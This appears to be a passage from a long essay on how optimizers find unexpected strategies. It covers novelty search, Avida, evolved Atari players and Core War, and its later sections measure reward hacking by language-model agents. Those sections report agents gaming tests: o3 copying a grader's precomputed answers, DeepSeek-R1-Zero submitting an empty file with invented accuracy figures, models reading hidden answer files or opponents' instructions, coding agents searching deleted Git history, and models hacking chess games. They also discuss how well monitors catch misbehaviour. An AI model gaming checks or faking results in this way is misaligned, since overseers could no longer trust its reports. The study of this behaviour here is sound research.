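Go is the clearest example of the difference between the objective and the search, because human players and AlphaGo were trying to win the same game. Beheim traces rulebooks for the modern game back to 557 CE, so people had pursued that objective for more than a thousand years and still found AlphaGo's move 37 strange. They had also been learning from one another, which can leave some strategies unexplored. In 1996, for example, the celebrated player Go Seigen criticized a move in a popular opening, and the move soon vanished from professional play despite a respectable record of wins.

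## When search stalls or keeps finding the same answer

An optimizer can pass over good strategies, as Go players did when they dropped a respectable opening move. This can happen when its objective gives low scores to the first steps towards those strategies. Collections of anecdotes rarely include searches that got stuck this way or that gave the same dull answer on every run.

### A maze that penalizes the right route

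Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a goal, and its score is 20 minus its distance from the goal when time runs out. One corridor leads straight towards the goal but ends at a wall 2 metres short. The only open route leads away from the goal at first. A robot scores 20 for reaching the goal, 18 for driving to the wall, 10 for staying put and 6 for getting a third of the way along the open route. Selecting by score copies the robots at the wall and discards those partway along the open route, so the population gathers at the wall.

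Researchers call an objective deceptive when following higher scores leads away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) defines the term more loosely, counting a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. By that definition, the only sure way to tell whether a problem is deceptive is to run the search, and a failure could count as deception even if misleading scores didn't cause it.

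Lehman and Stanley evolved simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. Each robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the neural networks that steered the robots, starting with small networks and adding parts over the generations. In one version, fitness depended only on how close the robot was to the goal at the end of its trial. In another, which they call novelty search, a robot scored well for stopping where few others had stopped, regardless of the goal. A third version assigned fitness at random.

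The novelty score is an average distance:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's stopping point, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest stopping points of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier stopping points that were novel when reached. Once dozens of robots have stopped in the dead end, another robot that stops there scores almost nothing.

| Maze | Fitness is closeness to the goal | Fitness is novelty | Fitness is random |
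|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than ignoring the robots' behaviour. NEAT protects unusual networks from direct competition with the rest, but that didn't prevent the failure.

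Novelty search replaces the usual objective with a different one, although Lehman and Stanley describe it as abandoning the objective. The novelty score is itself a short measure that the search is designed to increase, and it changes as the archive fills. The experiment therefore shows how much the choice of objective matters, but not that a search can do without one.

They got a similar but weaker result with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs with each method, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres when fitness was the distance travelled. The best single gait from novelty search went 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the other method. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended in gaits of fewer than four steps. Early controllers all fall over, so rewarding distance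 favours falling a long way. Sims was surprised when tall creatures did this in 1994, but people who evolve walking robots now know it as a common way for the search to get stuck.

Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, tried rewarding surprise instead of novelty. Their algorithm uses recent generations to predict how the next one will behave, and rewards candidates that depart from the prediction. In their card-game example, if every card so far has been new, another new card is novel but unsurprising, while a repeat would be surprising. In four hand-made mazes and 60 generated ones, rewarding either novelty or surprise worked better than rewarding closeness to the goal, and rewarding surprise solved the generated mazes most often. Surprise here means departing from the algorithm's own simple forecast, so a robot that earns the reward need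 not surprise a person.

### The car that began as an alien

Stanley traces the idea of novelty search to an accident on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a set of images, the visitor picked the most appealing, and the site produced mutated versions of it to choose from next. Visitors could also start from pictures that other people had published. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman recount how Stanley was breeding from someone else's picture of an alien face when its eyes moved down and started to look like wheels, and a few choices later he had a picture of a car.

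Someone trying to breed a car would not have started with an alien face, and selecting for resemblance to a car would probably have eliminated it. Stanley and Lehman think this is typical of ambitious goals. The stepping stones to a distant goal often look nothing like it, so selecting for resemblance to the goal removes them. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its slope helps guide a search, and that searching for fixed objectives may limit what evolutionary methods can achieve.

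The car shows that a stepping stone can look unlike what it leads to. It doesn't show how often that happens, because people retell the successes and not the alien faces that led nowhere. Picbreeder also relied on human visitors to select images, and Stanley recognized the wheels as wheels. An algorithm that rewarded any change at all might have missed them.

Some ambitious objectives have clearly worked, such as those of AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve, but both systems had help finding stepping stones. AlphaGo had expert games and well-matched opponents, and AlphaEvolve had a language model to suggest changes. A result from Avida supports Stanley and Lehman's diagnosis, because its hardest logic function, EQU, never evolved when it was the only function that earned extra energy. But EQU often evolved when simpler functions earned energy too, so fixing the problem didn't require abandoning objectives.

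Lehman and Stanley's method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which stepping stones matter, but it does depend on novelty being hard to achieve. With two outer walls removed (last row of the table), a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs. How easily a candidate can be different seems to matter more than how many ways there are to describe the difference. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once, which gave them 400 numbers to compare instead of two, novelty search in the enclosed maze did about as well as before.

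They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, since it doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the elbow-walking robot, is another hybrid of novelty and objective-based search.

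### Crouch, punch, repeat

A search can also settle early on a solution that scores very well. Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, evolved small programs that took the screen's pixels as input and chose a joystick action. A program's fitness was its score for a whole game, and each run tested 10,000 programs.

In Kung-Fu Master, the player fights off attackers who approach from the sides. The evolved program mostly repeated a crouching punch, with some sideways steps. Over five runs it averaged 57,400 points, against 22,736 for a professional human tester and 40,835 for the best deep-learning program in the comparison. In Centipede, one early program ignored the screen. It held the joystick down and left while firing constantly, which kept it in a corner that most enemies don't reach. Later programs learned to dodge, but most went back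 to the corner afterwards.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to measuring fitness as the total score over a whole game. If one action is good on average, a program that always uses it gets a high total straight away. A program that is just starting to react to the screen makes mistakes and scores lower, even if its descendants might have done better. Constant actions also take very little code, so the bias towards simple outcomes may have made them easy to find.

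It is debatable whether these programs are evidence against optimizers finding unexpected strategies. Wilson and colleagues call the programs' simplicity disconcerting and say that they don't seem to have learned about the game. Yet one of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand, beat their usual score, and now uses no other attack. By the usual test of originality and effectiveness, the punch is a novel strategy, though a simple one, at least for that researcher.

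The results also depended on the game. In Boxing, where the opponent moves around and hits back, the same method produced a program that tracked the other boxer and pinned it against the ropes with jabs. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get past several hazards before scoring, the evolved programs scored zero. If every early candidate scores zero, selection cannot favor the more promising ones. None of the seven other artificial players in the comparison averaged more than 67 points, while the human tester got 4,367.

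### Measuring whether novelty runs out

Artificial-life researchers have long hoped for open-ended evolution, the kind that doesn't stall and that life on Earth seems to show. In 1991, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed testing for it by measuring what they called evolutionary activity. Each component of the system, such as a gene or a type of organism, gets a counter that goes up for as long as the component survives. A high count suggests that the component is useful, but it may just have been lucky. To tell the difference, researchers run a "shadow" copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same rate but selection is random.

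For example, if hardly anything in the shadow copy lasts longer than 200 time steps, a component that lasts 1,000 steps in the real system probably persists because it helps. Researchers can then check whether new components keep passing the 200-step mark or stop doing so once the system has found the useful ones.

Lehman and Stanley write in their review of this work that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty. In Polyworld, a flat simulated world, agents with neural networks began to flock and forage without being rewarded directly for it, but then innovation seemed to slow. Geb passed Bedau and Packard's test but showed nothing like the diversity or complexity of nature. So either Geb lacked something important or the test didn't measure what people cared about.

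A stalled search can also find something new later. Richard Lenski, who led the Avida study of EQU, also started the LTEE, a long-term experiment with 12 populations of bacteria. Lenski made their environment as simple as possible, expecting this to limit the opportunities for new functions, and writes that this expectation was wrong. In the best-known case, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. This took more than 30,000 generations, so an observer who stopped at 30,000 would have missed it.

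Counting new things is not enough either. A maze robot can go on stopping in slightly different places forever, and as Lehman and Stanley admit, a human observer won't find that interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, deal with this by requiring the output to be learnable as well as novel. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one item after another and tries to predict later items. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

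- **Novelty.** For any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with a larger expected error, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the history always helps. If t < t′ < T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching the set to unrelated kinds of noise, each channel is new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the second condition fails.

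Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien who knows far more than we do finds nothing new in them. AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, and call AdA open-ended only on that timescale.

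They also count AlphaGo as open-ended, partly because people can learn from its play. They cite Shin and colleagues as evidence and say that humans improved their win rate against AlphaGo. But Shin and colleagues measured the quality of moves in games between humans, which is good evidence that people learned from Go programs in general and weaker evidence that they won more often against AlphaGo.

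A search that settles on one strategy isn't open-ended by this definition, because once every robot slides on its belly, the next robot is easy to predict. But we can't tell from this whether the first slide was a surprise, or whether a second search would also produce sliding.

### Running the same evolution again

The best-documented reruns are the 50 Avida populations, 23 of which evolved EQU, using between 17 and 43 instructions. The lower figure is slightly misleading because Lenski and colleagues counted necessary instructions by blanking them out one at a time, a method that missed the backups built into that program. The figure therefore does not show that evolution found a shorter program than the best they could write by hand, which had 19 instructions.

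The routes to EQU differed as much as the programs did. Just before EQU appeared, the parent program could perform between four and eight of the eight simpler functions, and each of the eight was missing in at least one parent. Lenski and colleagues also ran 360 populations without rewarding one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 34% of them, and at least once for every combination of unrewarded functions they tried. In the main experiment, each population tested about 12 million programs on average, out of more than 10^70 possible ones. There must be a great many ways to build EQU, since so many populations found one after testing so few programs.

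On some of these routes, fitness fell before EQU appeared. In one population, a mutation cut a program's fitness by more than half by disabling a simpler function. Only two organisms ever carried that version of the program, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind immediately before EQU. Selection can evidently cross a deceptive stretch of only a step or so.

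These reruns all had the same starting point. Biologists measure how much the starting point matters with a design that Michael Travisano and colleagues first applied to bacteria. Suppose two founders score 10 and 20 in a new environment, and each founds three populations there. The first founder's populations end at 48, 50 and 52, and the second's at 58, 60 and 62. Adaptation raised the overall average from 15 to 55. The differences within each group of three are due to chance, since those populations had the same founder and conditions. The gap of 10 between the two groups' averages is due to history.

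In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami found that Avida populations adapted quickly when moved to a new environment, but that their history still affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, asked whether a longer history has a stronger effect on later evolution. They evolved ten populations from one ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions, and sampled each population early, midway and late, the last after tens of thousands of generations. They then used each of the 30 samples to start ten populations in each of two new environments, 600 in all. One environment rewarded the old 38 functions plus 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

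In the environment that still rewarded the old functions, the final fitness of populations with the longest history depended as much on that history as on adaptation. In the environment that rewarded only new functions, adaptation had a much larger effect than even the longest history. Selection hardly affected genome length, which depended mostly on history and chance in both environments.

Even before the move, the ten original populations had reached very different levels of fitness, and the differences grew with time, although all ten had the same ancestor, environment and rewards. So repeated runs can differ in how well they perform as well as in how they do it, and more time doesn't necessarily make them more alike.

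### Convergence in Core War

Most of these experiments compare runs by fitness or by whether they evolved a function that the objective rewarded. Some agreement on these measures is unsurprising, because selection pushes every population towards the same function. A better test is whether independent runs resemble each other in ways that the objective did not directly reward.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A warrior can, for instance, scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, or copy itself to many places so that it is hard to wipe out. The researchers began each of 96 runs with a different human-written warrior. In the first round, a language model wrote and altered programs until one did well against that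 warrior. Each later round searched for a program that did well against the champions of earlier rounds.

Kumar and colleagues tested each champion against 317 human-written warriors and treated the resulting list of 317 scores as the champion's behaviour. To compare how the champions were written, they used a model that converts text into a list of numbers and applied it to each champion's source code.

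Over the rounds, champions from different runs behaved more alike and beat or tied with more of the human-written warriors. Their source code stayed as varied as at the start. Kumar and colleagues had expected each run to settle down, partly because one new opponent makes less difference as the list of old ones grows, but they had not expected separate runs to converge on similar behaviour.

The effect is weak. It shows up only in averages over many runs, and on the researchers' fitted curve, complete agreement would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Some of the effect may also come from the scoring, because as warriors from every run beat more of the same opponents, their lists of scores will tend to look more alike even if they win by different methods. All 96 runs also used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, whose biases could have made their results similar. The source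 code stayed varied, which counts against that explanation, though a summary of a program's text may also pick up superficial differences such as names and comments.

Kumar and colleagues' results, averaged over all the runs, give some more direct evidence of a shared method. In these averages, the fittest warriors split into many simultaneous processes while using little of the memory. An opponent has to stop every process to win. Among warriors with few processes, the better ones spread across more of the memory.

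AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether simple formulas could predict human chess concepts, such as the balance of material or the safety of the king, from the activity inside its network. For many concepts they could, and their accuracy improved as training went on. This suggests that AlphaZero came to track many of the same features of the board that people do, though it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

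### What repeats and what varies

Implementations rarely match between runs. Avida's populations built EQU from different instructions, and the Core War champions' code varied as much after many rounds as after one.

When searches succeed, separate runs evolve the same function much more often than the same way of performing it, as happened with EQU in Avida. Whether a search succeeds can depend on what it rewards. In the hard maze, the same algorithm reached the goal in 39 runs with one reward and in 3 with another.

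People usually describe a strategy by its behaviour, which falls somewhere in between. Behaviour seems to repeat most when one simple behaviour does very well and is easy to find, as with the crouching punch, or when the range of opponents is so wide that anything too specialized does badly, as in Core War. If a strategy of this kind surprises its designer on the first run, the second run may well produce it again from different code.

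## How often surprises happen

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted these into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exposed, solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and results that resembled something in biology. They conclude that surprising results are common in practice, and suggest that surprise may even be a universal property of complex evolving systems.

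The 90 submissions can't show how often surprises happen, because nobody knows how many experiments they came from. Suppose the people on those lists had run 10,000 experiments between them. If 1% of these had ended in a surprise, the submissions would include 90% of the surprises. If half had, they would include less than 2%.

### How stories get into a collection

Striking stories were more likely to be submitted, and more likely to be chosen when the organizers picked what they call the "greatest hits". Everyone behind a selected story also became a co-author of the paper, which gave researchers a reason to submit surprising results but not expected ones.

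Lehman and colleagues also describe a bias in the other direction. They say ordinary papers leave surprises out because many scientists think a subjective feeling like surprise has no place in a paper, because the surprise often had nothing to do with the research question, and because authors by convention present their final successful experiments as if they had run no others.

Some researchers nearly overlooked their own surprising results. While simulating the evolution of genomes, Carole Knibbe noticed that genome size varied with the mutation rate, but thought this trivial. A bioinformatician she met in a corridor told her it was a scoop, because no model had predicted the effect for the non-coding parts of a genome. In another project, a master's student named Frénoy found populations that kept a cooperative gene that put its carriers at a disadvantage, while most other populations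 lost it. Frénoy took this for an uninteresting artifact until colleagues at a lab meeting pointed out that the gene overlapped with an essential one, as some genes do in nature. Mutations could hardly remove the cooperative gene without disabling the essential one.

Both biases can be strong at once. The published stories may be much stranger than a typical surprise, while most typical surprises go unrecorded. Correcting for only one bias would make an estimate worse, and nobody has measured either from these collections.

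Lehman and colleagues proposed surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, and mentioned measuring physiological signals while people work. A survey that asked for memorable surprises would produce another collection of anecdotes, whereas one that asked what happened in each person's last ten experiments would at least make it possible to estimate a rate. The answers would still depend on memory, which favours vivid cases and is open to hindsight bias.

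In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues called such behaviours common, but they didn't say how many systems behaved as intended either. They put the list they maintain at around 60 examples, taken from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of their spreadsheet made in 2021 or later, has 74 lines, but two are headings and several entries take up more than one line, so it holds at most 62 cases.

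At least 12 of these entries also appear in Lehman and colleagues' paper, so the two collections partly repeat the same evidence. The strength of the evidence also varies. The evidence for one entry, about a robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back, is a tweet. Another entry describes a flaw in a video game but notes that it may be an intentional feature.

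The collections are good evidence that unexpected strategies occur in many kinds of systems and in many laboratories. They don't show how often, because they would be just as long if such strategies were rare and people reported them diligently.

### The network that learned the weather

Anecdotes also change as people retell them. In one of the best-known stories in machine learning, an army wants a neural network that can spot tanks in photographs. The network sorts the researchers' photographs perfectly but then fails in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

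Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions of this story and could not find a primary source for any of them. The versions disagree about almost everything:

- The research took place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1990s.
- The network had to tell tanks from empty woods, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs.
- What gave the answer away was the clouds, the angle of the shadows, or two rolls of film that somebody had developed differently.
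- Researchers discovered the mistake within hours, or only when the system failed in front of military officers.

*Detecting Tanks* quotes a version printed in 1992, which already calls the story a "legend".

Branwen traces the probable origin of the tank story to a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, in which the speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin objected that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. He does not say that anyone tested this explanation. In the usual version of the story, the weather is reversed.

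Branwen thinks the talk was probably about work by Kanal and Randall, who did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the system worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report on the research describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made Fredkin's shortcut hard to learn. The secrecy may also have helped the rumour, since nobody could publish results that contradicted it.

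In a similar story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The story comes from a 2016 paper, for which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice what was wrong with it. By the following year, someone was retelling it as if the flaw had been unintended.

Branwen accepts that data sets contain giveaways like these, so the tank story's lesson is sound even though the event probably never happened. But people can repeat a story for decades because it teaches a good lesson, even if it isn't true. Lehman and colleagues went to the original experimenters, which rules out their stories being entirely made up. They still made smaller errors, such as claiming that Thompson's clockless circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

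### A rate of 30% and how to read it

Language-model agents are easier to study systematically because researchers can give the same model many tasks, log every command, and report an exploit rate, the share of attempts in which it used a loophole. In one of the best-known examples, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model engaged in reward hacking in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (cited in Roth, Samanta and colleagues, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026).

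Unlike the anecdotes, that figure is a share of a known total, but it describes only one model on one set of tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups and states that they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in leading models.

METR found its cases by having people and language models inspect what the agents did. This method can catch exploits that nobody anticipated, but it also makes mistakes. METR (2025) later tested monitors, language models that read the record of a run and look for misbehaviour, on a large set of labelled runs. The best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the runs with misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the runs without it.

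Errors of this size matter most when hacking is rare. If 300 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, a monitor that catches 85% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of other runs will flag 255 runs with hacks and 35 without, for an apparent rate of 29%. If only 10 runs contain a hack, it will flag eight or nine of them and about 50 others, for an apparent rate of nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. A low rate is therefore unreliable until someone has read the flagged runs.

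### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. It gave 13 models a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files for four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing missing records from several files. Each kind has six steps. Some attempts covered a single step, and others a chain of up to seven linked tasks. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

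Two programs marked each attempt separately. One, outside the agent's reach, recomputed the right answer and checked the agent's answer against it. The other searched the log for six kinds of exploit, including copying answers from stray files, altering the scoring code, and making up the results of skipped steps. An attempt could therefore be marked as both correct and an exploit.

In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. In one run, o3 used two commands to list the task folder, find the grading system's file of precomputed answers, and copy them out. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained model the task required, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

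Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1-Zero runs from 10.0% to 18.5%, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. On harder versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available, the two Claude models used exploits in 1.8% and 1.2% of attempts. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Exploit rates on this benchmark therefore depend on the tasks and the level of security as well as the model.

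Thaman planted no loopholes and modelled the set-up on common practice, but the count includes only behavior that matches the rules. One rule flags any agent that opens the grading system's folder, so whoever wrote it had already thought of o3's trick.

To check the rules, Thaman read 50 attempts the rules had flagged and 50 they had not. Three of the flagged attempts were false alarms, and none of the unflagged ones contained an exploit. But finding none in 50 is consistent with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged attempts, which is higher than the measured rate for eight of the 13 models. Thaman acknowledges that the rules may miss new kinds of exploit and calls the rates lower bounds.

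### Planted loopholes in 21 games

Roth and colleagues planted the loopholes themselves, which removed most of the doubt about detection. They took 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the player access to a small set of files alongside the game. In the 13 single-player games, one file held the answer. Five of these games also had a deliberate bug, and the player could see the faulty code. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the program let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, a player could read its opponent's private instructions, or write text that the opponent would see on every turn.

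The software recorded a hack whenever a player read the wrong file, wrote to it, or used the bug. Each of 12 models played every game in five sequences of three rounds, remembering earlier rounds, and the hack rate is the share of sequences with at least one hack. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Read the answer | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Wrote to opponent |
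|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another, and their figures support this. Across the 12 models, the correlation between how often a model reads the answer and how often it reads the opponent's instructions is only about 0.2, and the correlation between reading the answer and using the bug is practically zero. Chance accounts for some of this, because each model's rate for the bug comes from only about 25 sequences. But if a model's behaviour with one planted loophole predicts so little about its behaviour with another, its average over four of them is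 a poor guide to what it would do with a fifth kind.

The rates also depend on whether hacking is counted per round or per sequence of rounds. A model that hacked in 10% of single rounds, independently each time, would hack at least once in 27% of three-round sequences and 65% of ten-round ones. In practice, rounds aren't independent. In a separate test with ten rounds of Wordle, models that hacked once almost always did so again.

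Detecting an exploit with certainty also doesn't show that it was intentional. The instructions didn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues admit that a model might open one out of curiosity. A weak player could trigger a bug by accident, for instance by making an illegal move in Tower of Hanoi that the faulty program accepts. Such accidents may partly explain why the bug column has the highest average of the four. However, Roth and colleagues also found reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules just before breaking them.

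### Searching for an answer that wasn't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied coding agents on 20 tasks from outside the public benchmarks. The tasks came from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel, and each was a fix or small addition that the project's developers had since made. Such projects store their history in a system called Git, and an agent may find the real solution there if whoever prepares the task doesn't remove it.

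Gui removed every later change from the Git history, cut off the network and made the files read-only, so the agents could only analyse the code and propose a plan. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, attempted each task three times, and Gui searched the records for signs that they were looking for the answer. The mildest sign was trying to reach later versions of the project. Searching Git's internal storage for deleted changes was more serious, and searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests was the most serious.

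Nearly every model did some of this, and at least one model tried it on all but two of the tasks. One of those tasks involved a fault in the build system, where Gui regards looking through installed packages as ordinary engineering. Excluding that task, models made at least one suspicious search in 35 of the 72 pairings of a model with a task in the last ten tasks, or about half. Across those nine tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code made no such searches, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash made them in eight. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a separate baseline, did nothing suspicious on any of the 20 tasks.

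These numbers are probably higher than they would be in everyday programming, because Gui chose tasks at the edge of what the models could solve. The line between searching for an answer and ordinary work is also debatable, since a programmer might have good reasons to list the installed libraries. None of the searches could have succeeded, so the study counts attempts to find a loophole rather than strategies in the sense used here, which have to raise the score.

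The study began when Gui, who was looking for suitably difficult training tasks, read through the agents' records. Gui expected to see reasoning errors and was surprised to find the agents searching the project history instead. Some observers already knew of the strategy, because other people had reported similar behaviour on public benchmarks in 2025. Gui then sorted the searches into categories and counted them. After that, new instances raised the exploit rate but no longer surprised anyone.

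### Exploit rates and surprise rates

A surprise rate is the share of runs or tasks with a high-scoring strategy that no informed observer had listed beforehand. An exploit rate can be high when the surprise rate is zero, and the other way round. Suppose 1,000 runs all score well and divide up like this:

| | On the designer's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solution | 880 | 30 |
| Loophole | 80 | 10 |

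The exploit rate is 9%, counting listed and unlisted loopholes, and the surprise rate is 4%, counting unlisted loopholes and unlisted solutions. A detector that flags only listed loopholes would flag 8% of runs and miss every surprise. If the designer closes those loopholes and the 80 runs switch to listed solutions, the exploit rate drops to 1% and the surprise rate stays at 4%. If some of the 80 runs use new loopholes instead, the surprise rate rises while the detector flags nothing.

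Roth and colleagues' rates fall entirely in the left-hand column, because they planted every loophole they counted. The rates reflect both a model's willingness to use a planted loophole and its ability to find one, since models hacked less when the loophole was better hidden. Thaman's rules and Gui's categories could in principle include a strategy that nobody had listed before the runs, but neither study recorded such a list. METR's inspectors could notice any kind of exploit, but their 30% is an overall rate of hacking that doesn't separate exploits they had foreseen from those they hadn't.

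None of the four counts includes legitimate strategies that were unexpected. If an agent solved one of Thaman's tasks by an ingenious, honest method, the scoring would mark it correct but wouldn't record that the method was unexpected. Exploit rates are useful for choosing a model or securing a test, but they can't show how often simple objectives lead to unexpected strategies. They don't even set a lower limit on that frequency, because someone might have anticipated every exploit counted.

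### A study that would count surprises

Measuring a surprise rate would mean recording predictions before the first run. One workable design has five steps:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from a large pool, such as all the experiments that a group of laboratories plans for the coming year. Choosing tasks with a reputation for odd results would inflate the rate.
2. Give several informed observers the objective, the code of the environment and a description of the optimizer. Each observer lists up to ten strategies that might score well, with a probability for each and another for "something else". The organizers then lock the lists.
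3. Run every task 20 times and keep all the results, including the failures.
4. Ask judges who haven't seen the lists to watch or read each high-scoring run and describe how it got its score.
5. Ask a second group of judges whether each description matches an entry on the lists, and whether the designer would accept the solution.

The limit of ten strategies stops observers from listing everything they can think of. The organizers would also have to decide how specific each entry must be, because "exploits a bug" would match nearly any fault in a simulator. For the toy robot, "slides on its belly" is specific enough for a stranger to recognize in a video, but "doesn't walk" is not. The organizers would need to define a high score in advance too, or the judges could decide afterwards that an awkward case hadn't scored well enough to count.

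If 20 of the 100 tasks produced a strategy that was on nobody's list, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 13% to 29%. If none did, the true share could still be nearly 4%. Twenty runs per task would reveal most common strategies but not all rare ones, since a strategy that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

The cost would depend mainly on the optimizer. Thaman paid between $5 and $50 per attempt, so 2,000 attempts by similar agents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, plus the judges' time. Many evolutionary simulations would be far cheaper. Reading the results would be harder than running the optimizers, because software that searches for known patterns can't do it.

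To help interpret the older anecdotes, a second group of observers could see the same materials plus one of the strategies that turned up, and say whether they would have listed it. If 60% said yes when only 20% of the first group had listed it, hindsight would be making surprises look three times as predictable as they were. Readers of Lehman and colleagues' collection could then judge how much to trust their own feeling that a loophole was obvious.

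Observers who worked through many tasks would also learn from them. If their lists missed fewer strategies in the last ten tasks than in the first ten, they would have become better at predicting what optimizers do. If the lists had not improved but the probability they assigned to "something else" had risen to match how often it happened, they would have learned only how often to expect a surprise.

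## Whether more capable optimizers surprise more

A study could record people's predictions beforehand, run a weak optimizer and a strong one on the same tasks, and see which surprised people more. Existing research mostly compares how often optimizers exploit loopholes, and the systems it compares tend to differ in several ways at once.

Palisade Research, for example, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, while the later o3 hacked it in 88% of its runs. o3 was more capable, but it had also gone through more reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these figures whether the capability or the training mattered.

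Ability here means the range of strategies a system can find and carry out. Developers usually increase it from one model to the next while also adding reinforcement learning and changing how they train the model to respect people's intentions. These changes could move the exploit rate in different directions.

### Larger networks and a blocked on-ramp

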